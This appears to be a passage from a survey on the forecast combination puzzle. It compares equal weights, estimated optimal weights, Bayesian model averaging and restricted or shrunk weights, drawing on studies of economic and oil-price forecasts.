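In *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, Elliott (2011) documented the puzzle with forecasts of American GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. He formed all 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had at least 15 quarters in common, estimated optimal (Bates–Granger) weights on the first two thirds of each group's record, and tested them on the rest. The optimal weights necessarily had lower squared error than equal weights on the data used to estimate them, but equal weights did better on the later data for 64 percent of the groups.

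### The cost of estimating weights

The most common explanation is estimation error. If the estimated weight $\hat w$ varies independently of the forecasts, it adds

$$\operatorname{var}(\hat w)\,\operatorname{var}(f_1-f_2)$$

to the variance of a two-model combination, as *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains. A poorly estimated weight does little harm when the forecasts are nearly the same, because any average of them is then nearly the same too.

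In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the best weight on the first model is 0.74. An estimate of this weight from 40 forecasts has a standard deviation of about 0.34, which adds 0.025 to the expected squared error. The best weights reduce that error by only 0.012 compared with equal weights, so estimating them adds about twice as much error as they remove. The forecaster would need about 84 forecasts, or 21 years of quarterly data, for the estimated weights to do as well as equal weights.

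In general, estimating weights for $m$ forecasts from $T$ observations raises the expected squared error by a proportion of about $(m-1)/T$. Some of Elliott's groups had only 10 quarters for estimation, which implies an increase of about 20 percent for three forecasts.

Smith and Wallis (2009) made this argument for the case where the optimal weights are equal, so estimated weights can only add noise. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, restate the result that the loss is approximately the average squared difference between the two combined forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues treated the weights as random from the start and, according to Wang and colleagues, found that estimated weights can bias a combination even if every forecast in it is unbiased, and can give it a higher variance than fixed weights would.

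### Why the possible gains are small

Estimation error explains the puzzle only if the gain from optimal weights is small. Elliott shows that equal weights are optimal whenever every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum. This is true when the errors have equal variances and equal correlations, but also in many other cases. The gain is close to zero near any of these cases.

He also derives the largest possible gain from using optimal rather than equal weights when all the error variances are equal and none of the correlations or optimal weights is negative. Equal weights then raise the squared error by at most 11 percent with three forecasts and 25 percent with four. In the worst case, two forecasts have uncorrelated errors, while the errors of the others are perfectly correlated with each other and their optimal weights are zero.

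Only one of the 1,229 pairs of professional forecasters in Elliott's data had negatively correlated errors, and few pairs had correlations below 0.4. If the two useful forecasts in the three-forecast example have a correlation of 0.4 instead of zero, the largest gain falls from 11 percent to under 5 percent.

His simulations show when estimation pays. With four forecasts and 40 observations, the expected cost is 3/40, or 7.5 percent.

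| Loss from equal weights if the best weights were known | Squared error of equal weights relative to estimated weights |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 |
| 12.5% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.12 |

Estimated weights therefore won in the designs where the possible gain exceeded the cost.

Equal weights can also be best for density forecasts. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) studies a class of scores that includes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If all the forecasts have the same expected score, the best fixed weights maximise the expected disagreement between the forecasts. Under a further condition, related to the equal-correlation case for point forecasts, the best weights are equal.

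### When the best weights change

Weights estimated from past data can also be wrong for the future. Suppose the two models in the example, with a correlation of 0.9, swap their error variances. The old optimal weights now give an expected squared error of 1.032, while equal weights still give 0.997. Relative to equal weights, the loss after the swap is three times the gain before it. Even with no estimation error, the old weights are worth using only if the forecaster expects at least three quarters of the forecasts to come before the swap.

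*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that Hendry and Clements showed that optimal weights may do worse than a simple average when all the models are wrong and the predictors undergo breaks. It also cites Huang and Lee, who point out that economic predictors are often weak. Forecasts based on weak predictors have similar accuracy, so their optimal weights are close to equal.

As with discounting, using only recent errors speeds up adaptation but increases the estimation error.

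### Are the comparisons too weak to tell?

Frazier and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the usual statistical tests rarely detect a better combination. They simulated a series that depends on its last two values, and combined two models that each used one of them. They fitted the models and weights to half of each sample and tested the forecasts on the other half. When the best weight on the first model was 0.25, a test of equal weights against estimated ones detected the difference less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000 observations, which is 250 years of quarterly data. The results were similar for squared errors and log scores.

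They trace the problem to the usual two-step procedure of fitting each model separately and then estimating the weights. The expected score is flat near the best weights, so differences between weights have little effect compared with the noise from estimating the models' coefficients. They propose estimating the coefficients and weights together, which removed the puzzle in their application to S&P 500 returns.

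This is a convincing warning against treating "no significant difference" as proof that equal weights are best. The remedy, joint estimation, has narrower use because it is impractical for thousands of regressions and, as in Yao and colleagues' experiment, can do worse than stacking in small samples. A weak test also does not explain why equal weights had the lower error in most of Elliott's groups, since estimation error can cause that directly.

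More recent work has also found narrow gaps. *The Simulacrum* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to combine two standard families of time-series models. The network beat an equal-weight average of separate networks for the two families in about 49 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the data set.

### What restrictions on the weights do

Predictive-likelihood weights are never negative and always sum to one. Error-based methods can drop either restriction. For example, *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) allows negative weights when combining forecasts of the stock market's excess return, to hedge against systematically biased forecasts.

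Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) examine the effects of these restrictions in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*. Weights that sum to one keep the combination unbiased if every forecast is unbiased and the weights are uncorrelated with the forecasts. Requiring non-negative weights rules out giving one of two similar forecasts a positive weight and the other a negative weight. Every added restriction worsens the fit to past data and usually increases the bias, but limits how much the weights can vary from sample to sample.

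In their analysis, the expected squared error has no finite upper bound when the weights are unrestricted or only have to sum to one, because individual weights can be arbitrarily large. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one gives a smaller upper bound than requiring only non-negativity. These bounds describe the worst case, so they do not show that the restricted combination will be more accurate in a particular application.

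In the example with a correlation of 0.98, the best weights are 1.63 and −0.63, but an estimate from 40 forecasts has a standard deviation of about 0.74. If negative weights are ruled out, the best weights are 1 and 0, and the lowest possible squared error rises from 0.983 to 1.000. This increase is smaller than the 2.5 percent that estimating the unrestricted weights adds to the squared error.

Zou and colleagues also describe a result by Jagannathan and Ma that helps explain why such a crude rule works. Requiring the weights to be non-negative has the same effect as lowering some of the estimated variances and covariances and then computing unrestricted weights. Most negative weights come from high estimated covariances, some of which are high only by chance.

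Forecasters can also shrink the estimated weights towards equality. With a correlation of 0.9 and 40 forecasts, the expected squared error is 1.010 for estimated weights, 0.997 for equal weights and 0.994 for weights halfway between the two. Going halfway halves the random variation in the weights, which removes three quarters of the squared error that this variation adds, and keeps three quarters of the possible gain over equal weights. Diebold and Shin proposed a version for many forecasts that first drops some of them and then shrinks the remaining weights towards equality.

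Elliott suggests computing the simple average of every subset of two or more forecasts and using the subset whose average had the lowest past error, which avoids estimating weights. This method was the worst of three in 12 percent of his groups of three forecasters, compared with 29 percent for equal weights and 59 percent for estimated weights. Equal weights were most often the best method, in 45 percent of the groups.

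### Three models of the American economy

The studies above mostly concern point forecasts. Amisano and Geweke (2012), in *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, compared equal weights with Bayesian model averaging (BMA) and optimal pools for combining density forecasts. They jointly forecast seven US series, including GDP growth, inflation and the federal funds rate, one quarter ahead for the 184 quarters from 1966 to 2011. The training sample ran from 1951 to 1965.

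The three models were very different. The first was a dynamic factor model that summarised 12 series with three common factors, the second was a structural model by Smets and Wouters based on economic theory, and the third was a vector autoregression with 231 parameters.

| Forecast | Total log score |
|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model | −1083.86 |
| Structural model | −1097.03 |
| Vector autoregression | −1122.43 |
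| BMA | −1084.96 |
| Optimal pool, weights updated every quarter | −1043.41 |
| Equal weights | −1036.72 |

BMA's log score finished 1.10 (ln 3) below that of the best model, the largest possible gap with three models and equal priors. The factor model ended with odds of about 520,000 to 1 over the next-best model, so practically all the BMA weight was on it.

Equal weights scored 48 points higher than BMA. Their combined density at the outcome was typically 30 percent higher, or about 4 percent per variable, because it is a joint density for seven variables. An equal-weight pool of three models always has at least a third of the density of that quarter's best model. BMA loses this protection once nearly all its weight is on one model, and a single bad quarter for that model can then greatly reduce BMA's score.

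The optimal pool scored no more than 7 points below equal weights. The best fixed weights chosen with hindsight cannot score below equal weights, so the shortfall reflects the difficulty of estimating weights in real time. In the earlier test with 42 models of daily share returns, the forecaster had thousands of observations, and the optimal pool scored 7 points higher than equal weights. The macroeconomic record was much shorter, and the first weights were estimated from only a few quarters.

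Amisano and Geweke used the data as revised by February 2012, so the scores do not measure how the methods would have performed with the figures available when each forecast would have been made.

The method of computing the densities mattered as much as the combination method. Plugging in the most probable parameter values instead of averaging over the posterior lowered every model's score, by 31 points for the structural model and 143 for the vector autoregression. It also changed the ranking, putting the structural model ahead of the factor model by about 960 to 1. A forecaster using predictive-likelihood weights would therefore have settled on a different model.

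### Are the combined densities reliable?

Density forecasts are well calibrated if events occur as often as the forecasts imply. To check this, a forecaster records the probability integral transform of each outcome, which is the probability that the forecast gave to values below that outcome. Over many forecasts, these probabilities should be spread evenly between zero and one. For example, about a fifth of outcomes should fall in the lowest fifth of their forecast distributions.

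Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, applied several such tests to normal densities from a large set of models, many of them regressions with one predictor plus past values of the variable being forecast. Most models failed at least one test, but combinations did better. Equal weights gave well-calibrated densities for output growth, particularly a year ahead, and BMA did so for inflation, particularly a quarter ahead. Both combinations failed some tests at other horizons or for the other variable.

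Rossi and Sekhposyan did not compare the methods' scores, so their results do not show that equal weights forecast output growth more accurately than BMA. A forecast that repeats the long-run distribution of inflation every quarter may be well calibrated and still provide no information about the next quarter's inflation. The study does show that posterior weights can produce reliable densities, and that the better-calibrated method can differ between two variables from the same economy.

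### When performance weights win

Equal weights work well only if someone has already removed the poor models. Suppose two models have error variances of 1 and 3 and a correlation of 0.5. The expected squared error is 1.43 with equal weights, 1.07 with weights inversely proportional to error variance, and 1.00 with the better model alone. With 40 forecasts, predictive likelihood would put almost all its weight on the better model. The optimal weights would lower the error only to 0.99, so relying on the better model loses almost no accuracy.

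Equal weights often perform poorly with large sets of automatically generated models. In the earlier study of exchange rates with 2,048 vector autoregressions, equal weights had a lower average log score than BMA, DMA and even a random walk.

Estimated weights also outperform equal weights when a forecaster can learn them from many series. Wang and colleagues report that the second most accurate method in the fourth Makridakis competition used 42 features of each series, such as its trend and seasonality, to set weights for nine forecasting methods. It used a large collection of series to learn how the weights should depend on these features, which makes estimation error much less of a problem than it is for a forecaster with a single inflation series.

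Luo, Kang and Luo (2025), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*, report much larger gains for a single series. Their weights depend on hidden variables that change over time, which a particle filter estimates by simulating many possible paths and giving more weight to those that fit the outcomes. The method also accounts for how far each model's forecast lies from the others, and in their applications this increased the weight on models whose forecasts differed from the rest.

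For the real price of oil one month ahead, from 1992 to 2024, the method's root mean squared error was 1.34, compared with 2.24 for equal weights. For quarterly consumer price inflation, it was 0.227, compared with 0.392. These gains are large, but the algorithm as printed uses each period's outcome to reweight and resample the paths before it computes the forecast for that period. If the calculations followed this order, the forecasts used information that would not have been available at the time. Luo and colleagues also chose starting values that minimised the CRPS, which favours the method unless they used separate data for the search.

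Their density scores for equal weights are also puzzling. For oil, the individual models had average log scores between −1.93 and −1.98, but the equal-weight combination scored −2.99. Because the logarithm is concave, an equal-weight linear pool can never score below the average of its members' scores. Their benchmark must therefore have combined the densities in some other way, or the estimated scores contain large errors.

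For oil, Bayesian model averaging with weights from the full sample had the same error as equal weights one month ahead and an 8 percent higher error three months ahead. When the weights used only predictive likelihoods from a rolling 24-month window, the error was 4 percent lower than with equal weights at one month and 3 percent lower at three months. For inflation, the rolling version's error was 7 percent lower.
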